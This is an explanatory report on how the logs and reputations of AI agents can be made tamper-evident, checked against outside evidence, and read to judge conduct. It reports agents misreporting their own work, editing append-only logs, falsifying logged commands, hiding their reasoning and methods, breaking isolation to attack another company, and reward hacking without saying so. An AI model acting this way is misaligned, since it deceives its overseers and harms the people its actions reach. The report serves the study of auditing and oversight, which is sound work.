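To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the firm supplies the entry and two hashes, d and p. The reader computes c from the entry, q from c and d, and the root from p and q, then checks that it matches the root a witness has stored. Changing entry 3 would change the root.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so proving that an entry is in a log of a million (about 2²⁰) entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similarly short proof can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so a witness can confirm that the firm has only added to its log.

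*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines the two structures by chaining an agent's entries and grouping them into Merkle trees. It also publishes evidence of the entries on a blockchain, where the firm cannot withdraw it. The design explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, since the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

### What neither structure proves

A hash doesn't show whether an entry is true. If the cleaning agent makes up 200,000 directory answers and logs them, the chain and the tree will protect them as well as they would real ones.

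Neither structure can reveal an event that nobody wrote down. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the agent can leave out an event and number the remaining entries consecutively. Sharif's draft requires an agent that resumes after a crash to insert an entry documenting the gap, but that depends on the agent's cooperation.

The firm can also keep two logs. It might show one customer a log with a disputed job and everyone else a log without it. Both logs have a valid chain and a valid root, so readers discover the deception only if they compare roots, which strangers have little reason to do.

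### When agents misreport their own actions

Logs can be false even when nobody intends to deceive. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a password secret and then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its local email setup and claimed the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

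Ash then described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The next day, the researchers heard that another agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list for accessing and deleting confidential information without authorization. Ash was apparently listed for a deletion that it had reported but that never happened.

Another agent, Jarvis, listed only six emails when someone other than its owner asked for all those received in a 12-hour window. When asked to cross-check, it listed 18. The agents could also edit their daily logs, which were supposed to be append-only.

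Shapira and colleagues also report vulnerabilities to identity spoofing, in which one party poses as another, and warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority. An agent that logs "instruction from owner" because of a display name will record an impostor's instruction as genuine. A signed order like the one in entry 1 guards against this, unless someone has stolen the signing key. Agents can also get identities wrong without an attacker. An agent called Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two.

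The experiment was designed to show that such failures can happen and gives no estimate of how often they do. It also let untrusted people message the agents, which the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran them, warns against. But a deployed cleaning agent would also have to deal with strangers, and its own claim to have finished a job is weak evidence that the job is done.

### Evidence from outside the agent

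Figuera proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the services an agent calls sign receipts for what they observed. When the cleaning agent contacts the directory, it presents a token containing its principal's public encryption key. The directory verifies the token, answers the query and signs a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the answer. It encrypts the receipt so that only the principal can read it, then publishes it to a public log. The agent never holds the directory's signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a query it didn't make.

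Sello is meant to protect a principal from its agent and from whoever hosts that agent. A reputation system also has to protect customers from the principal. Only the cleaning firm can decrypt its receipts, so it could show customers the favorable ones and withhold the rest.

A customer or auditor would want the directory's own list of queries. Zhao recommends comparing the agent's log with an independent record in both directions. If the agent logged 200,000 lookups and the directory recorded 40, the agent made up the others. If the directory recorded lookups that the agent's log lacks, the log is incomplete. This comparison can test both truth and completeness, but only for actions that must pass through the directory.

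Figuera acknowledges several limits. An agent that does its damage without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. A service can also collude with the agent's operator, and services currently have no reason to issue receipts at all. A directory that charges per query may be an exception, since it already needs records for billing. Entry 3 is a harder case because the agent edits the record on its own machine and no outside service is involved. Here the retailer can compare the entry with the file it gets back.

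The two sides of a deal can also countersign each other's records. The retailer and the cleaning agent could both sign a hash of the delivered file, so that neither could later substitute a different file. Signet, a project Figuera compares with Sello, already has the service sign its responses with its own key. But whoever signs second can refuse, and a purchasing agent that means to withhold payment has a reason not to acknowledge delivery.

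If the file passes through a platform, the platform can record the delivery whether or not the retailer signs. Sharif recommends that, once agents have verified identities, a component other than the agent should write the log, such as a gateway that handles all the agent's traffic. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial gateway that records refused actions as well as permitted ones. Refusals can reveal misconduct that a log of completed actions would miss, such as an agent's fifty failed attempts to open another customer's files.

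Sharif's draft assumes that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter entries. For the agent's customers, that holds only if the cleaning firm doesn't control the recorder. A gateway run by the firm can expose a faulty agent but not a dishonest firm. A marketplace that both sides use would be a more credible recorder to the retailer, though it might protect a supplier that brings in a lot of fees. The agent must also have no way around the gateway, because an audit cannot establish whether an action bypassed every recorded path, according to Zhao.

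Outside witnesses help prevent a firm from rewriting its log or showing different logs to different readers. Several witnesses can sign each new root after checking that it extends the previous one, and customers can reject any root without those signatures. The firm could then show two customers different logs only if the witnesses signed both. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend using more than one public log when a deployment must withstand the compromise of one. Witnesses compare hashes and don't observe the work, so they would sign a log full of invented lookups.

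Specialised hardware can provide evidence about the software that produced the record. In remote attestation, the processor measures the program it loads and signs the measurement with a key built into the chip. A customer can then check that the firm ran an unmodified copy of the recorder it claims to have used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes an open specification for such records, developed by the security company OPAQUE with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft. A TRACE record links the hardware environment to the software, policies and tools an agent used.

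According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, attestation shows whether a record is authentic, and a public log shows whether the record existed as claimed. A cleaning agent could have both kinds of evidence and still do the job badly, because an approved program can skip addresses. Attestation also shifts trust to the chip maker and doesn't cover work done on another machine. Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that remain even with every layer of their architecture in place: a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among all the operators, and a misaligned model behind the agent.

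### Auditing by replay

PeerReview, which Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel published in 2007, lets computers in a network audit one another without a central recorder. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of every message it sends or receives. It attaches a signed copy of the latest hash to each outgoing message, and the recipient returns a signed acknowledgement. Both computers are then committed to a record of the exchange.

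Each computer also has several others assigned as witnesses. Anyone who receives a signed hash from the computer forwards it to the witnesses. If two of these hashes can't belong to the same chain, the witnesses have proof that the computer kept two logs.

The witnesses also check whether the computer behaved correctly. They fetch its log, start a copy of its software from a saved state, feed in the logged messages and compare the copy's replies with the logged ones. Any difference is evidence of misbehaviour that a third party can confirm by repeating the check. A computer that doesn't provide its log remains under suspicion until it does. Haeberlen and his colleagues applied the method to a network file system, a peer-to-peer email system and a system for sending data to many recipients.

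If each computer has at least one honest witness, the method eventually exposes or casts lasting suspicion on any computer whose misbehaviour observably affects an honest one. It never produces proof against a computer that behaved correctly. A reputation system using this method would have a high detection rate and no false marks, at least for the kinds of breach the method covers.

The guarantee depends on software always giving the same output for the same input, which agents built on language models usually don't do. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words and picks among them at random, so two honest runs of the cleaning job can take different steps. Turning off the random choice may not be enough, because servers process many requests together and can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. If two words are almost equally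 likely, this can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ.

A witness may be unable to run the model because its provider has kept it private, updated it or withdrawn it. If the witness can run it, the replay takes about as much computation as the original job. A mismatch would also no longer prove misbehaviour, so a system that penalised mismatches would penalise honest agents too.

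Partial replay is more promising. A witness can rerun the ordinary software that merged the duplicates, since that part should give identical results. It can also look up a sample of the addresses again, but the directory may have changed since, so this check requires the directory to have signed its original answers. With access to the same model, the witness could check whether the model would plausibly have produced the logged words from the logged input. This could help reveal whether the firm had substituted a cheaper model, though the evidence would be statistical. A witness who finds that the agent looked up every address still has to judge whether it did the job competently.

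### Formats and legal duties in late 2026

No agreed standard for agent logs existed in late 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, hosts several proposals. It lists Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture as an individual draft, which means that they submitted it themselves and the IETF has not adopted it. The draft expires in March 2027. Sharif's format is also an unadopted draft, although it is marked as intended for the standards track. An IETF working group has adopted the authorization draft whose audit fields Zhao criticised, but that draft is still a work in progress.

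*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request, made in May, for a session aimed at forming a working group. The group would define common audit records and a way to pass identifiers between services, so that auditors could link an instruction to the actions that followed. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but held an AUDIT session at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco. The IETF's agenda describes the session as a "BoF, not a working group meeting" (a BoF, or "birds of a feather", is an exploratory session). The session excluded presentations of draft solutions, and its longest item was a half-hour discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter.

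The US standards agency NIST is at a similarly early stage. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that NIST is still looking for baseline requirements, such as how to identify agents, tell them apart from people and establish who delegated a task.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout the system's lifetime. According to Zhao, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Sharif's draft gives the original starting date of August 2026, which the EU has since postponed. An agent that corrects mailing addresses would probably not count as high-risk.

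For agents it covers, Article 12 may ensure that a log exists without making it useful to a prospective customer. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. The duty to record events also doesn't give strangers a right to read the records.

Commercial pressure may bring better logs sooner. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package that Zorz describes, told Zorz that vendors adopt it because it helps them win customers, and that insurers are starting to ask about tamper-evident logs. Kuan has an interest in saying this because he plans to fund the work by selling a witness service. He also admits that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

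### Who may read the log

A log detailed enough to check the cleaning agent's work also contains the retailer's customer list. Its entries reveal when the retailer buys, from whom and on what terms, all of which competitors would like to know. Logs can be even more intrusive when agents serve individuals. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That instruction reveals much more than visits to airline websites would.

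A common solution is to put hashes in the log and keep the contents elsewhere. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records and describes the hashes as impossible to reverse. That is misleading for data that an outsider can guess. For example, a computer can hash every postal address in a country and look for matches. Adding a long secret random number to each address before hashing it prevents this, and the firm can disclose the number to a reader entitled to check the entry.

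Hashes also don't hide the pattern of activity. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering even a bare hash in a public log reveals that an interaction took place and when. The identifiers that link one job's records across services can reveal roughly how large the job was and who took part. Using a different identifier with each service would reduce this exposure but make it harder for an auditor to follow the job from one agent to the next.

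Selective disclosure means showing a reader some entries and hiding the rest. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its log by default and can disclose one event at a time. With a Merkle tree, the cleaning firm could show the retailer every entry for the retailer's job and prove that each belongs to the published log. The retailer could then check the job thoroughly without learning anything about other customers' data.

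A client that saw only the log entries a firm chose to disclose would learn much less about the agent's reputation than one that saw the whole log. If the firm has done twenty jobs and faked ten, it can disclose only the ten honest ones, with valid proofs. Those proofs don't show what is in the hidden entries.

The retailer can counter this by choosing which jobs to inspect. The firm first publishes the root, which commits it to a numbered list of all its jobs. The retailer or an auditor then picks jobs from it at random, and any job the firm refuses to open counts against it. If one job in ten is a fake, a sample of 20 from a long list misses every fake about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and a sample of 45 does so less than 1% of the time. The firm could still leave a job off the list at the start, and sampling would not reveal it. Signed orders held by its customers, or a platform's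 count of deliveries, would help expose the omission.

Privacy law can require a firm to erase personal data, and Sharif's draft allows this by replacing the entry with a marker that keeps the entry's original hash. Readers can see that the firm deleted something and the reason it gave, but they can't check whether the entry also contained evidence of a faked job. Customers who treat every deletion as suspicious will penalise firms that comply with the law, but if customers ignore deletions, a dishonest firm can erase its worst jobs and give privacy law as the reason.

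An independent auditor could read the full log in confidence, before any deletions, and publish only its findings. This would keep the retailer's data private, but other customers would have to trust the auditor's account of a log they cannot see.

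## How a log is read and conduct is judged

A customer with a true and complete log still has to judge the agent that produced it. Suppose the log shows that the cleaning agent looked up the first 40 addresses in the retailer's file, got "no change" each time, and then marked the other 199,960 records as current without looking them up. The file passed the cleaning firm's automatic format check, and the agent reported that it had finished. Three weeks later, parcels started coming back to the retailer.

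The retailer can ask what happened, which agent and which step caused it, and why the agent did it. It can read what happened directly from the entries. To establish the cause, it has to rule out other culprits, such as a warehouse agent that printed the wrong labels. The agent's reasons are harder to establish, because at least three explanations fit the same entries:

- Honest error. The agent took 40 unchanged addresses as a sign that the whole list was recent. It didn't notice that the file began with the newest customers.
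- Poor instruction. The retailer's order asked for low directory fees, and the agent read this as permission to check a sample.
- Deliberate shortcut. The agent had learned that the firm's check covers only the format, so it did just enough to pass.

A customer who only wants a warning may not care which explanation is right, but it matters for deterrence, because a mark for following the retailer's own bad instruction is a false mark. A registry could ignore reasons and mark every failed job, but that would raise the false-mark rate along with the detection rate, which can weaken deterrence overall. People may be inclined to ignore an agent's reasons anyway. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) cites research which found that people judge machines mainly by their actions and other people by their intentions.

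Other jobs can help separate the explanations. If the agent looks up every address for customers who inspect their files and only 40 for customers who don't, honest error becomes hard to believe. This comparison requires many logs, and each must have been read correctly.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this by reading logs. The logs recorded failed attempts by 127 teams of agents to answer real-world questions. An algorithm had assembled all but one of the teams, and their logs had at most ten steps. The exception was Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents with logs of up to 130 steps.

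Three experts identified the agent and the step at fault in 184 failures. A step counted as a "decisive error" if the task would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly there and the later steps changed accordingly. If a log contained several, the experts chose the earliest. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the cases, which the three settled by discussion.

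OpenAI's GPT-4o, which read the logs, did much worse. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it saw the whole log at once. It found the right step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. On Magentic-One's logs, the best step accuracy was 8.8%, compared with 4.2% for random guessing. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer and was close to zero for logs of more than 90 steps.

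Newer models are considerably better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several of them on logs from the same collection. The table shows the best results for each kind of log.

| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-assembled teams | 66.7% (Opus 5) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Magentic-One | 82.1% (Opus 5) | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) |

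The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, so a single log could change the Magentic-One results by almost four percentage points. The gain over GPT-4o is still too large to be due to sampling error.

Zheng and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to pick out the faulty step from the internal activity of smaller models as they read the logs. When asked for the faulty step, Qwen 7B, a small open model, was right at most 14.3% of the time on the algorithm-assembled teams' logs. A probe of the same model was right 47.6% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' internal activity contains more information about the cause than their answers do. Some of the difference may instead come from training, since the probe learned from logs labeled with the correct answers and the model did not.

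A system that reads logs is much more accurate when it has trained on similar ones. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to rank the steps of a log by how likely each is to be the root cause. After training on logs from a large collection called Who&When Pro, the system put the right step first 91.4% of the time on other logs from that collection. On logs from collections it had not trained on, its accuracy was between 27% and 45%. A registry that handles thousands of address-cleaning disputes could therefore train a good reader for those disputes, but it might be of little use for disputes about travel bookings. A weaker reader can still save a human reviewer some time, since the right step was among the system's top five candidates 78% of the time on one set of unfamiliar logs.

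These accuracies limit how well a reputation system can deter fraud. If a reader blames the right agent two times in three, the detection rate cannot exceed 0.67, even when customers notice every failure. That rate is too low to deter the impatient cleaning agent. The other third of the blame falls on innocent agents, which raises the false-mark rate.

Reputation has an advantage here because it depends on many jobs. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, though often wrong about individual logs, correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall. Random errors average out in this way, but systematic errors don't. If a reader tends to blame whichever agent acted last, an honest delivery agent will get bad marks on job after job.

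Sometimes a failure has no single culprit. Suppose the address directory returned outdated answers, and the cleaning agent ignored a warning about this. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure. Under the earliest-error rule, the directory is at fault, but a customer might reasonably blame the cleaner, whom it paid to be careful. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several valid explanations, and reports that language models perform well when a test accepts more than one. A registry could divide the blame, but it would need a rule for setting the shares. The earliest-error rule suits engineers who want to know where to start repairs and have no particular reason to care whether the rule is fair.

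### Tying claims about work to evidence

A reader has less to reconstruct if the system checks each claim when the agent makes it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, propose a format called iCORE for this purpose. It has three parts:

- a graph of observable actions and their results, such as directory queries and answers
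- a graph of the work that the task requires, showing who is responsible for each item and whether it is open, blocked, submitted, accepted and so on
- a map that links each change in the state of the work to the actions and evidence that justify it.

In the cleaning job, "check the address in record 1,042" would be one item of work. The agent could not change it to "accepted" just by reporting that it had checked the address. The map would have to link the change to a directory query for that address and an answer that passes a validation test. The application's designers specify both requirements before the job begins. After 40 lookups, 40 items could be accepted and 199,960 would remain open, whatever the agent reported.

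The format also distinguishes an unfinished job from a falsely completed one. An agent that tries to close 199,960 items without evidence makes 199,960 unsupported claims, but it makes none if it leaves them open and says so. The paper calls a record work-sound when every claim that could affect a later decision traces back to recorded actions and valid evidence. It proves that a record that starts out sound stays sound if each update passes the check. In its experiments, using the checks to correct problems during the job, rather than only to observe, improved final performance by 15.1 percentage points in controlled runs and 31.0 percentage points with real language models.

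iCORE assumes "fully cooperative, non-strategic agents" working on one shared task, which is a poor description of a market. A strategic cleaning agent could send all 200,000 queries, ignore the answers and submit the old addresses. Every item would then have a query and an answer attached, and the agent would pass unless the test also compared the answer with the delivered record. The proof doesn't cover this, since a sound record shows that the work passed the test, and somebody still has to write a good test. In a market, the customer and the supplier would have to agree on the test beforehand, and the supplier would prefer an easy one.

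iCORE would still be useful between strangers if outside parties supplied the evidence, as when a directory signs its own answers. It would turn "did the agent do the work?" into a list of specific checks. It would not reveal why an agent skipped them.

### What written reasoning reveals about motive

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act. If the cleaning agent wrote "the check only tests the format, so I can skip the rest", the retailer would have strong evidence of a deliberate shortcut. If the agent mentioned only the instruction to save on fees, that would suggest a poor instruction was the cause, provided the text reflects what drove the decision.

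A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This second result is more worrying for a customer, because the cleaning agent's shortcut is of the same kind.

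Incriminating reasoning in a log is better evidence than innocent reasoning, because an agent has little reason to invent a confession, though it might misdescribe itself. The absence of a confession shows very little.

Scoring agents on their written reasoning could also make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a second model could catch far more cheating by reading an agent's reasoning than by looking at its actions alone. When they then penalised the agent in training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it eventually learned to cheat without revealing it. A reputation system could unintentionally have a similar effect. If customers avoid agents whose reasoning looks bad, firms will prefer models whose reasoning looks good, and some of those models will only be better at hiding their motives.

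Interpretability methods examine a model's internal activity instead of its text. Researchers at Anthropic used them in 2025 to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model's answer described the standard method of carrying the one. That answer was wrong, though not a lie in any useful sense, and only the internal evidence showed the error.

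In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe to detect dishonesty directly from the internal activity of a Llama model. With a threshold that produced false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, but they considered it too weak for a robust defence. The false-alarm rate may not hold for an agent that mostly handles suspicious invoices, since it was measured on ordinary chat. A deception probe would also miss an agent that skipped the lookups without thinking about its customer at all.

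Customers will rarely be able to use any of this. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which many companies keep secret, along with the full text of the reasoning. The data-cleaning firm may not have access either if it rents the model from somebody else.

### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gave outsiders an unusual chance to read agents' logs and reasoning together. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to examine the records. They had six days to study more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that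 included the agents' unedited reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) checked how complete its records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, although most of the transcripts had small gaps. They could also reconstruct approximately when each agent found the board and when it joined the attack.

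In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Even to reach this conclusion, METR had help from OpenAI, which answered its questions and supplied more data on request. A customer would not have that help.

The cause was harder to identify. One agent started the main message board, and another handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on it. Under the earliest-error rule, the agent that posted the first message might be blamed for everything that followed. But it had posted a request for help with its own task, and hundreds of other agents later decided for themselves to join. The test's design also contributed. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be completed as intended, and the agents that began looking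 for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

The reasoning text was most useful for understanding motive. Many agents worked hard to disguise how they had reached their answers, even though nobody was checking. Their actions alone would not have explained why, but their reasoning showed that they had read a paper about the test and wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts. The text also showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

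METR had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system could give an agent several motives, and it labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping peers. It judged that the main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and they considered these two motives hard to tell apart.

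Another possible explanation is that the agents treated requests on the board as instructions, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators did not look into this because it fell outside the agreed scope. A reader's comment on a Planned Obsolescence post giving one investigator's personal view of the incident suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicating and hiding information helped them do so. The records fit this explanation about as well as they fit loyalty to a group.

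Each transcript was too long for a person to read in full, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident, read them. These reader agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that its readers had lied.

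Even this limited reading used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI supplied free of charge. No customer would spend that to find out why a supplier botched a job worth a few dollars. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted, but the public cannot check this.

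The agents' reasoning may have been so informative because they had no motive to disguise it. They worked hard to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. If agents knew their reputations depended on their reasoning, investigators would have less reason to trust it.

### Refusing to serve a cheat

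One agent in the transcripts recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Most people would think better of it for that, but refusing would have lowered its score under a rule that rated agents by how readily they helped others.

An assessment rule determines how an observed action raises or lowers an agent's reputation. Suppose a purchasing agent is known to take cleaned files and never pay for them. It asks the honest cleaning agent to clean some files, and the cleaning agent refuses. Under image scoring, the rule in Nowak and Sigmund's model, the refusal lowers the cleaning agent's score, because the score depends only on what the agent did. Under standing, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, the cleaning agent keeps its good reputation, because it refused an agent known for not paying.

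In the cleaning example, working for the cheat earns the cleaning agent 0 points and refusing earns it 1. At δ = 0.6 and with a perfect record, a clean name is worth 5 points more than a marked one from the next round on, or the equivalent of 3 points now. If the agent loses its clean name by refusing, it gains 1 point but gives up 3, so it does better to work for nothing. Every other supplier reasons the same way, so the known cheat collects 5 points in every round despite its bad reputation, while an honest customer gets 3.

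Standing removes this problem because the cleaning agent can refuse, collect its 1 point and keep its good reputation. Pires found a related effect in a model of people and artificial agents with public reputations. Artificial agents that cooperated with everybody encouraged people to cheat, while those that refused to help players with bad reputations promoted cooperation.

Standing also requires more information. To judge the refusal, a reader has to know that the purchasing agent had a bad name. To check whether it deserved that name, the reader would have to examine its earlier dealings, then those of its partners, and so on. A registry avoids this by storing a current label for each agent. The cleaning agent should log the label it saw when it refused, so that if the registry later clears the purchasing agent, readers can still see that the refusal was reasonable at the time.

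Standing also gives dishonest agents an excuse to cheat customers with bad marks. They can look for such customers, or help create the marks. The usual models make this worse because they allow only two actions, cooperating and defecting. Refusing a cheat's order and taking its money for a fake job both count as defection, and the fake job earns 5 points if the customer has paid. A log shows which one the agent did, so a registry could excuse the refusal and still punish the fraud.

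### The leading eight

In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for rules that work by considering every rule that judges an agent as good or bad from three facts: what it did, its own reputation and the other party's reputation. There are eight combinations of these facts and two possible verdicts on each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa paired each rule with each of the 16 possible ways of deciding whom to help, for a total of 4,096 pairs.

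Eight of these, known as the leading eight, kept cooperation high and could resist invasion by players who behaved differently, even with occasional errors. The table shows the verdicts their assessment rules give.

| Agent's reputation | Other party's reputation | Verdict if the agent cooperates | Verdict if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Either | Good |
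| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Either | Either |

All eight rules give the same verdict in five cases. A good agent that cooperates with a good partner stays good. Any agent, good or bad, that refuses a good partner is judged bad, which exposes cheats. A bad agent becomes good again by cooperating with a good partner. A good agent that refuses a bad partner stays good, so the cleaning agent keeps its good name under all eight rules. Each of the three cells marked "either" can be good or bad, which gives eight possible rules.

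The rules differ most on whether to tolerate agents that serve cheats. Simple standing, the most lenient rule, always counts cooperation as good, while stern judging counts cooperation with a bad agent as bad. Stern judging puts more pressure on cheats because agents that serve them lose reputation too. This seems harsh for a real market, where an agent could lose its good reputation for serving a bad customer it had failed to look up.

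### When judges disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everybody holds the same opinion of each player. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Christian Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) tested the leading eight without this assumption. In its simulations, each player kept its own list of who was good, saw only some of the interactions and sometimes misread what it saw. Most of the leading eight were no longer stable. Even when one took hold, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common.

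Problems arise when two judges disagree about one agent. Suppose customer A thinks a retailer is a cheat, and customer B has misread a log and thinks it is honest. The cleaning agent refuses the retailer's order. A approves, but B concludes that the cleaning agent is bad and stops hiring it. A, which still thinks well of the cleaning agent, sees B refusing a good supplier and marks B as bad. One misreading has damaged the reputations of two honest agents. Onlookers who don't share opinions can't easily tell whether a refusal was exploitation or punishment, a difficulty Pires calls the punishment dilemma.

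Under stern judging, the damage is easy to calculate. A judge approves of an agent if it cooperates with those the judge considers good and refuses those the judge considers bad. Let u be the share of agents about whom two judges disagree, and m the probability that exactly one of the two misreads a given action. The judges will disagree about an agent after its next action if they already disagreed about its partner and neither or both misread the action, or if they agreed about the partner and exactly one misread it:

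new u = u(1 − m) + (1 − u)m

If each judge independently misreads one action in 20, the chance that exactly one of them misreads a given action is m = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Starting from full agreement, the two judges disagree about 9.5% of agents after one round, 17% after two and 44% after ten. The share approaches one half, where one judge's opinion predicts the other's no better than a coin toss. Any error rate above zero leads to the same limit, but lower rates take longer. Disagreement reaches 25% after about 17 rounds if each judge misreads one action in 100, compared with the fourth round if each misreads one in 20.

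More lenient rules slow this process. Under simple standing, serving is always good, so judges who disagree about a retailer will still agree about a cleaning agent that serves it. Each completed job can therefore resolve a disagreement. But leniency also protects the reputations of agents that serve cheats, and their service makes cheating worthwhile.

If both judges see the same log entry and neither can misread it, m is zero and no new disagreements arise. But the formula then leaves u unchanged, so under stern judging the judges must also start from the same opinions, or any disagreements from before the log was introduced will persist.

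Customers may still read the same log differently. The three experts in Zhang and colleagues' study had identical logs and clear guidelines, but they still disagreed somewhat about the uncertain cases before they discussed them. Whether the agent that stopped after 40 lookups made an honest mistake is at least as debatable. If each customer decides separately, m will be above zero again, even though nobody disputes the log's entries.

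If all customers used one published verdict, they couldn't disagree about an agent, but they would also share the verdict's errors. Suppose 20 customers each have a 5% chance of wrongly condemning an honest cleaning agent. If they judge separately, the agent will lose one customer on average. If they all rely on one judge with the same error rate, it will usually lose none but has a 5% chance of losing all 20 at once. The average loss is the same, but a small firm might not survive losing every customer at once. A shared verdict therefore needs an appeals process, and when an appeal succeeds, everyone who acted on the original verdict has to be told.

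Customers will also disagree because their needs differ. One may need accurate addresses and not mind a late delivery, while another needs the file by Friday and can accept some returned parcels. A registry can serve both by publishing what the agent delivered and when, alongside any verdict.

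## What a reputation is attached to when the agent can be changed or copied

A registry has to file each verdict under a name. A human seller's name belongs to one person, whose habits usually change slowly, but the name "cleaner-7" covers a model, a set of instructions, some tools and a store of notes. The data-cleaning firm can replace any of these between jobs without changing the name. Suppose cleaner-7 has botched 20 of its 1,000 jobs. That 2% failure rate may no longer be a good guide to the next job if the firm has since changed any of these parts.

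### Four hard cases

Suppose first that the firm replaces the model behind cleaner-7 with a cheaper one. The instructions, the directory licence and the firm's own checks stay the same, so the old record is still some guide to the new agent's work. If customers think there is an 80% chance that the new model works as well as the old one and a 20% chance that it fails at one job in five, they should expect a failure rate of 5.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%), nearly three times the published rate of 2%. If the firm doesn't announce the change, they will go on expecting 2%.

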